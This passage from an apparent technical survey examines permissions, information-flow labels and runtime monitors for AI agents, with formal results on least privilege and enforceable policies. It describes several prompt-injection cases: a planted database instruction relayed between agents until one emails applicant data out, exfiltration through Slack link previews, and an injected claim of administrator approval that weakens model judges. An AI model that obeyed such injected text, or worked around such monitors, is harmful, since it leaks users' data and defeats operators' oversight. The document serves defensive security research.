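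They found another leak in the ordinary software around CaMeL's interpreter. That software retries a program after a policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. Denning warned in 1976 that a program might deliberately cause violations so that its owner could read the secret from the record of failures.

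To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The guarantee allows for the randomness of language models but does not cover information leaked by whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks with its controls on as CaMeL did with its policies off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

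*Language-Based Agent Control* presents another way to reduce this drawback. In its agent, ELBA, the model that reads untrusted text can also call tools, but labels restrict those calls after it has read the text. ELBA completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks a CaMeL program before any tool runs. For example, if a rule requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeLoT can detect that the program lacks the approval step and have the model repair it. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

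Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. The first read a database of job applicants, the second coordinated the work, and the third was supposed to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator included it in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

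Peters-Gill and colleagues then sent instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Fewer tasks were completed with the added protection, but the drop was modest for the strongest models. All of these tests ran without data policies.

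*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. It reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES, which calls its planner with the full history at every step. Fake cookie banners and altered pixels still misled the model that read the screen. The plan stayed under the user's control, but the agent could act on false information about the page.

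### Labels that only rise

Label creep is why the agent couldn't email the firm's opening hours after reading Ada's message. Each time an agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label, and the basic rules provide no way to lower it again. The problem is worst in long tasks. Shah and Kathrotia point out that when an agent summarizes its history, one untrusted item can make the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately, or recording the source of each claim.

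Gregory and colleagues simulated groups of agents, without language models, and measured label creep as the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because their messages didn't raise the labels of intermediate agents. Dividing the work among more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also helped, although the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. The accounting firm could apply this by using a separate agent for each client, but no arrangement in the simulations prevented label creep entirely.

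More precise tracking can remove some labels that the data doesn't need. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a model's tool call and keeps only their labels. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed an influence in 3.9% of episodes. An operator who uses such estimates gives up the certainty that made labels attractive.

A correct label can still block legitimate work. If Ada and Ben own a rental property together, a reply to Ada may need figures from Ben's messages. The combined label allows only staff to read the reply. Better tracking won't change that, because the reply contains Ben's information. Someone at the firm has to decide that Ada may see those figures and then lower the label, a step called declassification.

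## Whether a task has one least grant

An operator can choose the smallest sufficient grant, as MiniScope's solver is meant to do, only if one sufficient grant is smaller than all the others. Definitions of least privilege often assume that one is. In a textbook draft, Schneider (2007) calls one policy stronger than another if it gives some users or programs fewer privileges, or requires more privileges for some operations. Least privilege then means finding "the strongest policy" under which the system can still do its job. In Schneider's example, a spell checker needs to read only the document and a dictionary. That task has an obvious least grant, but some tasks have several sufficient grants that no rule of this kind can rank.

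### Two minimal grants for one task

The accounting firm can prevent its agent from sending mail at Microsoft, and from deleting received mail at Google. Suppose another mail service offered a permission of each kind:

- mail.modify = {list, read, draft, delete}
- mail.compose = {list, read, draft, send}

The firm's task is still {read, draft}, and either mail.modify or mail.compose is sufficient for it. Only mail.modify allows deletion and only mail.compose allows sending, so neither footprint contains the other and both permissions are minimal. Mathematicians call a set in which no member is below another an antichain.

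Whenever two minimal grants have different footprints, neither footprint contains the other, so each grant allows something the other forbids. Both footprints contain the whole task, so the task doesn't need the operations on which they differ. The firm has to decide which excess to accept. If it keeps backups of its mail, it might tolerate deletion to rule out sending.

A platform has a least grant for every task it can support if and only if its footprints are closed under intersection, meaning that whenever two grants have footprints A and B, some grant has exactly the footprint A ∩ B. If the footprints are closed, the intersection of all the footprints sufficient for a task is the footprint of some grant, and that grant is the least. Conversely, a least grant for a task that needs exactly A ∩ B must fit inside both A and B and cover everything they share, so its footprint must be A ∩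 B. The three permissions in the earlier mail example nest inside one another, so every task there had a least grant, even if it was far too large.

### Counting conflicts in the Microsoft and Google tables

Xu measured how often real permission tables fail this condition. Google's table covers 517 APIs, and one method in it accepts any of 73 scopes. Microsoft's table for Graph links 919 permissions to endpoints, the addresses where programs request operations. It has separate entries for apps that act for a signed-in work user, apps that act for a personal account, and apps that act on their own.

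No public record shows which operations deployed agents combine, so Xu generated tasks from the structure of the tables. Google's APIs group methods by the resource they act on, so for each resource with 2 to 25 methods that need a scope, Xu made one task of all those methods. On Graph, each task was a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses began with the same two parts.

Xu then found every minimal grant for each task by exact search. For each operation in a task, the table lists the permissions that allow it, and a sufficient grant must include at least one from every list. In the mail example, "read" and "draft" each have the list {mail.modify, mail.compose}. The search finds the grants from which no permission can be dropped, here mail.modify alone and mail.compose alone. It then discards any grant whose footprint strictly contains another's. Both grants remain, so the task has no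 least grant. The search finished on every task.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | No least grant | Distinct sets of competing grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, app acting for a work user | 493 | 29.8% | 51 |
| Graph, app acting on its own | 450 | 30.7% | 45 |
| Graph, app acting for a personal account | 24 | 33.3% | 3 |
| Google, one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% | 24 |

Xu attributes Google's much lower rate to its finer scopes for each service. The result doesn't depend much on grouping methods by resource, since random combinations of two, three or five methods from one Google API gave rates between 3.4% and 4.0%. The same conflicts recur across tasks because related endpoints often accept the same permissions. The first row's 147 tasks without a least grant involve only 51 different sets of competing grants.

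These percentages describe the tables, so an operator's experience could be quite different. Conflicts might never arise for an agent that only reads calendars but arise every day for one that administers user accounts. The tables also omit restrictions to particular files or mailboxes, which could create further conflicts. Xu found no conflicts in a third collection of 1,263 API descriptions, but those descriptions mostly record how a program proves its identity, not what it may do afterwards.

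### Fewer methods or fewer changes

One of the Google conflicts concerns reading project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two scopes are minimal for this task. The scope `bigquery` allows 286 methods across 10 services, and 144 of those methods change something. The scope `cloud-platform.read-only` allows 565 methods across 27 services, of which 61 change something. (Xu identified changes from the type of web request, with an exception for methods that only read, so the count for the "read-only" scope may include some harmless calls.)

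An operator who worries that a manipulated agent will damage data has reason to choose `cloud-platform.read-only`. If the main worry is a leak, `bigquery` may be safer because the agent can reach less data. A similar choice arises on Graph for an app that manages application registrations for a work user. The app can hold Application.ReadWrite.All, which allows 243 endpoints, 153 of them for changes, or it can combine AppRegistration.Create with Directory.Read.All, which allows 297 endpoints but only 20 for changes.

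Xu compared competing grants on four measures: how many operations they allow, how many of those change something, how many services they reach, and whether they include any administrative operations. Two of the measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the competing pairs on Google. On Graph, the figure was 23.4% for apps acting for work users and 15.7% for apps acting on their own.

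For most of the other pairs, one grant is smaller on at least one measure and larger on none. An operator who accepts these measures can therefore reasonably choose the smaller grant, even though neither footprint contains the other. But counting operations treats them all as equally dangerous. In the mail example, mail.modify and mail.compose tie on the number of operations, changes and services, yet the firm could care a great deal which one its agent holds.

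The operator's choice of minimal grant can also greatly affect how much an agent can do. For editing a channel message in Microsoft Teams, one minimal grant allows 6 operations and another allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's service for app developers, the figures are 248 and 12,247. These are extreme cases. Across the distinct sets of competing grants, the widest grant typically allowed about twice as many operations as the narrowest on Google, and a little over three times as many in the two main Graph modes.

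### Risk scales and benchmarks with one right answer

A platform or a researcher can impose an order on permissions by giving each one a number. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4. An app that lists and creates permission grants on its own can use Directory.ReadWrite.All, which allows 355 endpoints, or DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which allows 11. Microsoft rates both 4, which may be fair because both allow the app to create permission grants, a powerful act in itself. But an operator who looked only at the rating would have no reason to prefer the narrower permission.

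Microsoft's scale gave the same level to 67.4% of competing pairs for apps acting for work users, and to 74.4% for apps acting on their own. Most of these ties occur because the scale has only four levels. The scale also gave the same level to 61% of pairs in which one grant plainly contained the other. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, competing pairs tied about as often as these ordered pairs. Microsoft's separate requirement for an administrator's consent distinguishes some of the tied pairs, so an operator should check both the level and the consent requirement.

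Researchers who test whether agents use more privilege than they need also rely on scales. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, tested how models choose among skills, which are written instructions for a type of job, and then among tools. FORTIS gives each skill and tool a level from 0, for observing, to 4, for bulk or administrative actions. If Γ(q) is the set of skills that can handle a request q, and ℓ(s) is the level of skill s, the right answer is

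s* = arg min ℓ(s), taken over all s in Γ(q).

FORTIS compares sets of tools by the highest privilege level in each, then by the number of tools. Li and colleagues wrote the requests and the skills so that only one skill would qualify at the lowest sufficient level. Two of the researchers checked 200 items and agreed on 193. They settled the other seven by discussion. Most of these disputes were about whether one broad tool or several narrow ones gave the agent less privilege. Operators face a similar question on Graph when they choose between one broad permission and a combination of narrower ones.

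Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a similar benchmark, ToolPrivBench, with 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, each sufficient for the task. Human reviewers discarded any scenario where the difference in privilege was unclear. A later experiment, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, attached labels such as "administer, 8/10" to tools, again using a single scale.

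These designs are reasonable for measuring restraint, because a model that takes a high-privilege tool where a clearly smaller one would do has made an identifiable mistake. The same scoring works less well on a real catalogue. Xu reconstructed the FORTIS levels for Google's scopes in three ways, and between 90.7% and 98.7% of competing pairs came out equal. Where two grants do get different levels, the ranking can reflect a preference that the operator doesn't share. The strictest of the three versions puts deletion at level 4 and most requests that send something at level 3. Under that version, the accounting firm should choose mail.compose, even if it fears a leak far more than a lost message.

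### How six models chose

Xu tested whether language models could choose well among real grants. For each of 285 Graph tasks, Xu showed six frontier models the minimal grants mixed with larger ones, in random order and without labels, and told them to choose the grant that gave the least additional authority. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but chose the one with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as small as the chosen grant on all four measures and smaller on at least one.

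The models would score almost perfectly on these decisions if a benchmark checked only for minimality. Yet 18.1% of their choices allowed at least twice as many operations as the narrowest option. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because a deployed agent has to compose its own request and may ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist. The models were also explicitly told to minimize authority, whereas the models in FORTIS were not and often chose larger skills than they needed.

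In another test, where every option was minimal, models given only the permissions' names picked the narrowest grant 54.6% of the time. They picked it 79.9% of the time when the prompt also gave the number of operations each grant allowed. Xu recommends that systems show the competing grants to whoever approves the request, and MiniScope's approval prompt would be a good place to show them. A clerk at the accounting firm might find "can delete mail" and "can send mail" easier to judge than a count of endpoints.

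### Whether anyone can compute the minimum

In *Least privilege and more* (2003), Schneider warned that writing policies for particular applications might be difficult in theory as well as in practice. Xu cites the article for the claim that nobody can compute the minimum privilege in general.

No general method can work out the least privileges of every program. For any program M, one can write an agent that runs M and then sends an email if M finishes. The agent needs permission to send only if M eventually finishes, so a method that could work out the agent's least privileges would also determine whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) uses this kind of argument to prove that no general method can decide whether a program will ever perform an action from a forbidden set. The question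 is decidable for programs with a computable limit on their running time, because a checker can run them and see whether they perform a forbidden action.

MiniScope's plans and Xu's tasks avoid this obstacle because each is already a finite list of operations, but someone has to supply the list. *Apples and Oranges* (2015) points out that the privileges software needs depend on how its developers build it, and that the most intuitive design may need far more than the minimum. Two agents can also do the same job with different operations. The least grant for a job described in words may therefore be unclear, even on a platform where every list of operations has a least grant.

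In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out in advance what access a task needs. Their benchmark, AuthBench, which is unrelated to the AuthBench used to test PAuth, has 120 command-line tasks. For each one, a model must specify which files an agent may read, write or execute. Models often left out access that the task required while granting access that it didn't. With more reasoning, each model became more consistent in its own type of error, granting either too much access or too little.

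Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two steps. A model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then reviewed each entry and removed what it couldn't justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested. AuthBench also scores policies against human-reviewed labels. According to Xu, AuthBench defines the right policy as the smallest sufficient one by size, although Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a task can have more than one such boundary if there are different ways to do it.

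### Searching a fixed list of permissions

Even when the operations a task needs are known, finding the grant with the fewest surplus operations can be hard. *Towards Better Understanding of User Authorization Query Problem via Multi-variable Complexity Analysis* (Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar, 2021) studies this problem for systems in which administrators bundle privileges into roles. A role corresponds to a permission on the mail service, and a privilege to an operation. The paper asks whether some set of roles covers everything a task needs with at most k surplus privileges.

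The problem is NP-hard, so probably no method can solve every large case quickly. The proof gives each role one surplus privilege that no other role has. The number of surplus privileges then equals the number of roles chosen, so minimizing the surplus means covering the task with as few roles as possible, which is a well-known hard problem. Requiring k to be small doesn't make the problem easy.

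However, the difficulty depends on the size of the catalogue. Crampton and colleagues also give a method whose running time roughly doubles with each role that carries any surplus. Gmail's 14 scopes allow at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Xu's exact searches and MiniScope's fast solver also suggest that the problem is rarely too hard to solve within one service.

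Finding some minimal grant is easy even in a large catalogue. The operator starts with every available permission and lists the operations outside the task from most to least feared. For each operation in turn, it removes all the remaining permissions that allow that operation, unless the rest would no longer cover the task. The permissions left form a minimal grant, because any smaller footprint would omit an operation that the operator had already found it couldn't exclude.

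The order of the list determines which minimal grant the operator gets. If the accounting firm fears sending most, it removes mail.compose and keeps mail.modify; if it fears deletion most, it keeps mail.compose. This ranking depends on what the firm would lose in each case, so the firm can't get it from any permission table.

Requesting permissions one step at a time, as the Model Context Protocol recommends, rarely made the total grant wider than necessary in Xu's simulations, although each choice could have added a different excess. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows of two to eight methods, each within a single Google API. Taking the narrowest grant at every step led to a minimal grant for the whole workflow in at least 98.8% of cases. Taking the widest minimal grant at each step exceeded a minimal grant for the workflow in only 5.5%. Graph's table lacks the information for the same test, so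 the result may depend largely on how Google's scopes nest.

### Adding the missing permission

The platform can remove any of these conflicts by adding a permission. If two sufficient grants have footprints A and B, the task lies inside A ∩ B, so a permission with exactly that footprint would be sufficient and smaller than both. The mail service in the example could add mail.draft = {list, read, draft}. The accounting firm could then forbid both sending and deletion instead of only one.

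Platforms could more plausibly offer some of the missing permissions than others. Between 27.8% and 46.0% of competing pairs reach different sets of services, so the new permission might have to span areas that the platform keeps separate. In another 5.2% to 12.7%, one grant allows more operations while the other allows more changes, and few platforms offer a permission that is narrow in both respects. Xu classes the rest as differences of granularity, which a platform might resolve by adding a permission between a broad one and a narrow one. This class includes every pair that the first two tests left over, so some of its cases may not be easy to fix.

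Each new permission also gives operators and users more to understand. Role mining addresses a related trade-off in organizations. Given a table of which users hold which privileges, the aim is to find at most r roles that reproduce it, so that a user holds a privilege exactly when one of the user's roles includes it. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) credits Vaidya and colleagues with first posing this problem and proving that finding the smallest set of roles is NP-hard.

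A small set of roles often can't reproduce the table exactly, so *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (Crampton, Eiben and colleagues, 2024) minimizes both the number of roles and the number of deviations from the table. A deviation may take away a privilege that someone needs or grant one that they shouldn't have, and the method lets an organization prohibit either type for particular users. It usually produces a range of compromises in which fewer roles mean more deviations, and the organization has to choose among them.

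## Which rules a monitor can enforce

The accounting firm's monitor can refuse deletions that the firm's mail provider would allow, but even a perfectly built monitor can't enforce every rule an operator might want. Schneider set out the basic limit in 2000.

Schneider considered every mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls, reference monitors and most protection in operating systems and hardware work this way. Compilers and theorem provers don't, because they analyze a program in advance and can learn about everything it might do. Some monitors, such as Progent, can refuse one call and let the agent continue. Schneider found that this option doesn't let a monitor enforce any more rules.

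### Why monitors enforce only safety properties

Call one run of a program an execution, σ, and let Π be the set of all executions the program could produce. Schneider defined a security policy very broadly, as any test that a set like Π can pass or fail. A monitor sees only the execution in front of it, so it needs a test Q that judges each execution alone. It can therefore enforce only policies of the form

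P(Π) is true exactly when Q(σ) is true for every σ in Π.

A monitor also can't base its decisions on future steps. Suppose the accounting firm wants its agent to file a copy of every message it sends. Just after the agent sends a message, the execution breaks this rule. The agent might file the copy in its next step, or it might stop there. The monitor can't predict which, so it has to reject the execution at once. Rejecting it is correct only if no later step could have repaired the violation. So for an enforceable rule, if Q(τ) is false for a finite execution τ, then Q(τσ) must be false for every continuation σ.

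A monitor must also reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps, so if Q(σ) is false, some finite beginning of σ must fail the test.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property. Every violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can undo it. (The term is narrow, and a program can satisfy a safety property and still do harm.) The firm's filing rule is not a safety property, but the firm could make it one by requiring the agent to file each message before sending it. The monitor could then block any message that the agent hadn't filed.

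### An automaton for "no send after a file read"

Schneider described these monitors as security automata, which consist of states and the steps that lead from one state to another. One example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Its diagram has two circles, "no file read" and "file read", and the program starts in the first. An arrow loops from "no file read" back to the same circle for every step except reading a file. A second arrow, for reading a file, leads to "file read". The only arrow from "file read" loops back to that circle for every step except sending a message.

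Suppose a program sends a message, reads a file, writes a draft and tries to send again. The automaton allows the first message because the program hasn't read anything yet. Reading the file moves the automaton to "file read", where it allows the draft. The diagram has no arrow for sending from that circle, so the monitor stops the program before the second message goes out.

This monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, but Schneider described an automaton whose state is an entire access matrix, with rules for who may add or remove rights. Monitors for AI agents also use automata. *Sapien* (2026) compiles a policy into an automaton, checks each proposed call against it, and updates the automaton's state when the call returns.

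A monitor that keeps a record of earlier calls can catch violations that can't be detected from any single call. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent's actions were each permitted, but in 22 of 60 runs they together exceeded what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the task made no measurable difference, while one that considered the actions in combination prevented every violation.

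The automaton also depends on a correct list of the steps that count as sending. Schneider warned that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule's author has to find them all. On a mail service, these might include inviting a stranger to a meeting.

### Access control, availability and information flow

Access control rules are safety properties. If the firm forbids its agent to delete mail, the agent can break that rule only by trying to delete a message, and the monitor can refuse the attempt.

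The availability rule that nobody should wait forever for a resource is different because no finite execution breaks it. However long someone has waited, the program could still provide the resource in its next step. Schneider made a similar point about a shop that takes payment for a service. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but the shop can still do nothing. Likewise, the firm's monitor could block all other work until the agent answers a client, but it couldn't make the agent answer.

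Information flow fails for another reason. Like noninterference, a ban on leaks compares different executions, so it is not a safety property.

Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose Tuesday and Thursday are free, and the assistant offers Tuesday if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting and Thursday if it is a confidential interview. Each message offers a time that is free, and only a comparison of the two runs shows that the interview affected the choice.

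Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which sees one run at a time and never blocks a compliant run can't catch any leak of this kind. Each run complies on its own, so the monitor has nothing to block. Using a better language model as the monitor doesn't help. Nine models approved the leaking runs almost every time when they judged the actions one by one, but flagged the leak when they saw both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. Even a monitor that compared them could offer only statistical evidence about an agent driven by a language model, since the agent might have chosen a different day by chance.

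### Using a stricter rule

An operator can sometimes prevent a leak by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. For example, a program that can't send anything after reading a file can't send the file's contents. Schneider noted that monitors said to prevent information flow work this way, by enforcing a rule that prevents leaks but also forbids some harmless executions.

At the accounting firm, a "no send after a read" rule would stop the agent from answering any client whose message it had read. Labels can be less restrictive, but the same difficulty limits how precise they can be. Labels that follow only copied data miss the assistant's leak, because the message contains just a free time. If the monitor blocks every message once the assistant has seen the reasons for the user's appointments, it prevents the leak but also blocks honest offers. The firm had the same problem when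 its agent couldn't email the opening hours after reading Ada's message.

### Monitors that suppress or insert actions

Schneider's monitors can only allow a step or stop it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, asked what a monitor could enforce if it were able to edit the program's actions. They compared four kinds:

- A truncation automaton can only stop the program, like Schneider's monitors.
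- A suppression automaton can also drop an action and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can stop the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can do all of these.

Ligatti and colleagues required a monitor to be sound (everything it outputs obeys the rule) and transparent (it preserves the meaning of any execution that already obeys the rule). Without transparency, a monitor could enforce any rule that permits inactivity by blocking everything.

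If the program can produce any sequence of actions and the monitor must pass on each permitted action before it sees the next, the extra powers add nothing, and all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties. Suppose an execution breaks a rule but a later action could repair the violation. The monitor has to change the execution in case the program stops there. But if the program would have gone on to repair the violation, the monitor has altered an execution that obeyed the rule.

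Editing becomes useful when the monitor has information about what the program will do. Suppose every program in a system acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and then releases it. The operator now wants to allow only one use. A monitor that can only stop programs would have to halt some of them before they released the resource. A suppression automaton can drop the second use and let the release through.

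Editing is also useful when the monitor can hold actions back. Ligatti and colleagues describe a market where customers must pay for the apples they take, either before or after taking them. If a customer pays first, the edit automaton holds the payment until the customer takes the apples, then releases both together. If a customer takes apples and doesn't pay next, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the transaction. An edit automaton can enforce any rule of this kind on finite executions, provided that a computer can check each execution against the rule. It holds back the program's actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them.

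### Why an agent's monitor can rarely hold calls back

An agent usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, quote an email example from a paper by Ligatti and colleagues. A monitor can't pretend to send a message and hold it back until it sees whether the program misuses the reply, because the recipient can't reply until the message is actually sent.

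Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to agents whose calls have irreversible effects. Ray proves that a monitor that decides on each call before it takes effect can enforce only safety properties, and so fewer rules than an edit automaton. Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. A monitor that must decide immediately can't recall a payment it has allowed, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. Letting the monitor replace one call with another doesn't enable it to enforce more rules.

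The operator can often avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation first. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, so a simple monitor could enforce it by refusing any unconfirmed payment. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a monitor based on edit automata that inserts a request for the user's confirmation before a high-risk operation, so the agent doesn't have to ask for it.

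The accounting firm can also hold back messages if the agent doesn't need replies during its current task. The agent could queue them, and the monitor could release them in the evening if the whole day's work complied with the rules. The monitor could then enforce some rules that it can't enforce by deciding on each call separately, but clients would have to wait for their answers.

### Actions that a monitor can only observe

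A monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because every violation happens at an identifiable moment, but a monitor can't prevent the violation because it can't stop time from passing. If the rule limits the number of program steps instead, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the program.

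*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) added to the theory a distinction between controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, and actions it can only observe. Monitors can only observe clock ticks. Most can also only observe an administrator's changes to people's roles, although they can use these changes when deciding on later actions.

Basin and colleagues then gave an exact condition for when a monitor can enforce a rule. Every violation must come from a controllable action, so that the monitor can always prevent it. This means that if a sequence of actions complies with the rule, it must still comply after any observable action that could come next. A computer must also be able to decide whether a finite sequence is the beginning of a compliant execution, and a program that has done nothing must comply. Schneider had shown only that an enforceable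 rule must be a safety property. The newer condition is also sufficient, so a monitor exists for every rule that meets it.

Basin and colleagues illustrate the condition with two rules about time. One forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but only a login can break the rule, and the monitor controls logins. It records the failure, counts the ticks and refuses every login until enough ticks have passed (four in the formal version of the rule).

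The other rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. Suppose the monitor observes a request followed by three ticks. The program can still comply by delivering before the next tick. If the fourth tick comes first, the program breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent this because it can't block a tick. The monitor could have blocked the request, but then it would also have blocked requests that the program was going to fulfill on time.

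The accounting firm's rules divide in the same way. The monitor can enforce a rule that the agent send nothing for a client after the client withdraws consent, as long as someone reports the withdrawal to the monitor. It can't prevent the withdrawal, but it can block every later message. It can't guarantee that the agent answers each client within a day.

### Checking whether a rule is enforceable

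For a small automaton with one possible next state for each action, software can easily check whether a rule meets this condition before anyone builds a monitor for it. The software looks for a compliant state from which an observable action leads to a violation. In the delivery example, it would find the state after the third tick.

The difficulty of checking whether a rule is enforceable depends on the language in which the operator writes it. Basin and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for regular languages, the rules that a finite automaton can describe. The check needs memory that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size, but the hardest cases probably take impractically long. For a logic that can express time limits, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially. In both cases, the same methods also produce a monitor if the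 rule is enforceable.

For context-free languages, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine for every rule whether a monitor can enforce it. An automaton for such a rule needs a stack, a memory from which it always removes the most recent item first. One of Basin and colleagues' examples requires a program, after a failure, to undo all its earlier steps in reverse order before it continues. They worked out by hand that a monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure might interrupt the undoing.

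Ray found a similar boundary for a simpler check, whether a rule can ever block anything. No program can answer this for every policy with two counters that can go both up and down. The question becomes decidable in a more limited language, where counters only go up and the monitor compares them only with fixed limits. An operator gives up little by using this language, because it can still express a spending cap for each recipient or a ban on sending after a user revokes access.

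### Rules that depend on a judgment

These results assume that the monitor can determine what each call does. A payment's amount is a number in the call, but deciding whether an email contains personal information requires judgment. If a language model makes that judgment, the monitor's guarantee is only as reliable as the model's answers.

Ray tested this with an agent driven by a small language model, running 949 trials under each condition. Without a monitor, 45 attacks succeeded. A monitor with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A monitor with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12% of calls but let 30 attacks succeed, which was not a statistically significant improvement. These models are far weaker than the best ones available, so the results are better evidence that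 the trade-off exists than of how large it is now.

Attackers can also influence the judge. In a separate test, Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text the judges read. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Rules about past events can have a similar weakness even if no model judges them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that more discriminating rules about timing and earlier data depended on parts of the record that an attacker could write.

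### Effects that the platform produces itself

Khoury and Hallé refined Basin and colleagues' division by separating the power to prevent an action from the power to cause one. They class sending email as an action that a monitor can suppress but not insert. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) explains that a monitor's powers over an action depend on the system's functions and on how the system connects to the monitor. On someone else's platform, the provider decides both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise observes that a monitor's position determines which operations it can see and which effects it can block.

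The accounting firm's monitor controls the agent's calls, but not what the mail service does afterwards. Once a forwarding rule exists, for example, the service forwards mail without another call from the agent, so the monitor has to refuse the call that creates the rule.

Link previews on Slack, a workplace messaging service, are a less obvious case. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* explains that Slack's servers fetch every web address in a message and, by default, show a preview. Each fetch sends the address to the website's owner. If hostile text leads an agent to post a link to the attacker's site with a client's income written into the address, Slack will send the attacker that figure before anyone clicks. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes this flaw in Anthropic's Slack connector for AI agents, which Anthropic has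 since retired.

In Basin and colleagues' terms, posting the message is controllable, but fetching the link is at best observable. Slack notifies apps when users post links to websites that the apps have registered, but not about links in the apps' own messages. The operator's monitor may therefore never detect that Slack fetched the attacker's link. This monitor can't enforce a rule that allows the post but forbids the fetch, so the operator has to restrict the post.

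The operator could refuse every message that contains a link, or allow links only to listed websites. It could also allow links on the condition that the call turns previews off. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* lists separate settings for text pages and for media, and Slack fetches nothing if both are false. Slack advises developers to consider turning previews off for messages written by a language model. In Progent's notation, the rule might be:

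`allow post_message when { unfurl_links == false and unfurl_media == false }`

The monitor should refuse a call that leaves these settings out, since Slack would then use its defaults. Alternatively, it could fill in the two settings itself and let the message through. Replacing the call doesn't make more rules enforceable, but it avoids blocking a useful message over a missing setting. Neither approach stops a colleague from clicking the link later, which would send the same address to the attacker. To prevent that, the operator would have to restrict the links themselves.

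The operator can't turn previews off with Slack's permissions, because the scope for posting, `chat:write`, covers messages with previews and messages without them.

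## Whether finer permissions and deny rules close the gap

Slack could let operators turn previews off by splitting `chat:write` into one scope for messages with previews and another for messages without them. A platform can also keep its existing permissions and give operators more ways to combine them, such as deny rules that remove part of what a grant allows. Either change can increase a permission model's expressive power, the range of policies it can represent.

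### Deny rules on the mail service

The mail service in the accounting firm example had three nested permissions, so grants alone could express only 4 of the 64 possible sets of operations. Suppose the service now also supports deny rules. It still refuses any operation that no rule allows, and a deny rule overrides a grant.

An operator can now subtract one permission from another. Granting mail.full and denying mail.modify leaves {send, set forwarding}. Granting mail.modify and denying mail.read leaves {draft, delete}, and granting mail.full and denying mail.read leaves everything except listing and reading. With these three additions, the service can express 7 sets.

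Negated conditions, which make a rule apply only when something is false, let the firm allow one more set of operations. The firm could allow an operation if mail.read covers it, or if mail.full covers it and mail.modify does not. These rules allow {list, read, send, set forwarding}. Deny rules can't produce this set, because every permission that covers drafting also covers listing and reading, so a denial that removes drafting removes those too.

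| Rules the service accepts | Sets it can express | Smallest set with read and draft | Smallest set with send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants only | 4 | list, read, draft, delete | all six operations |
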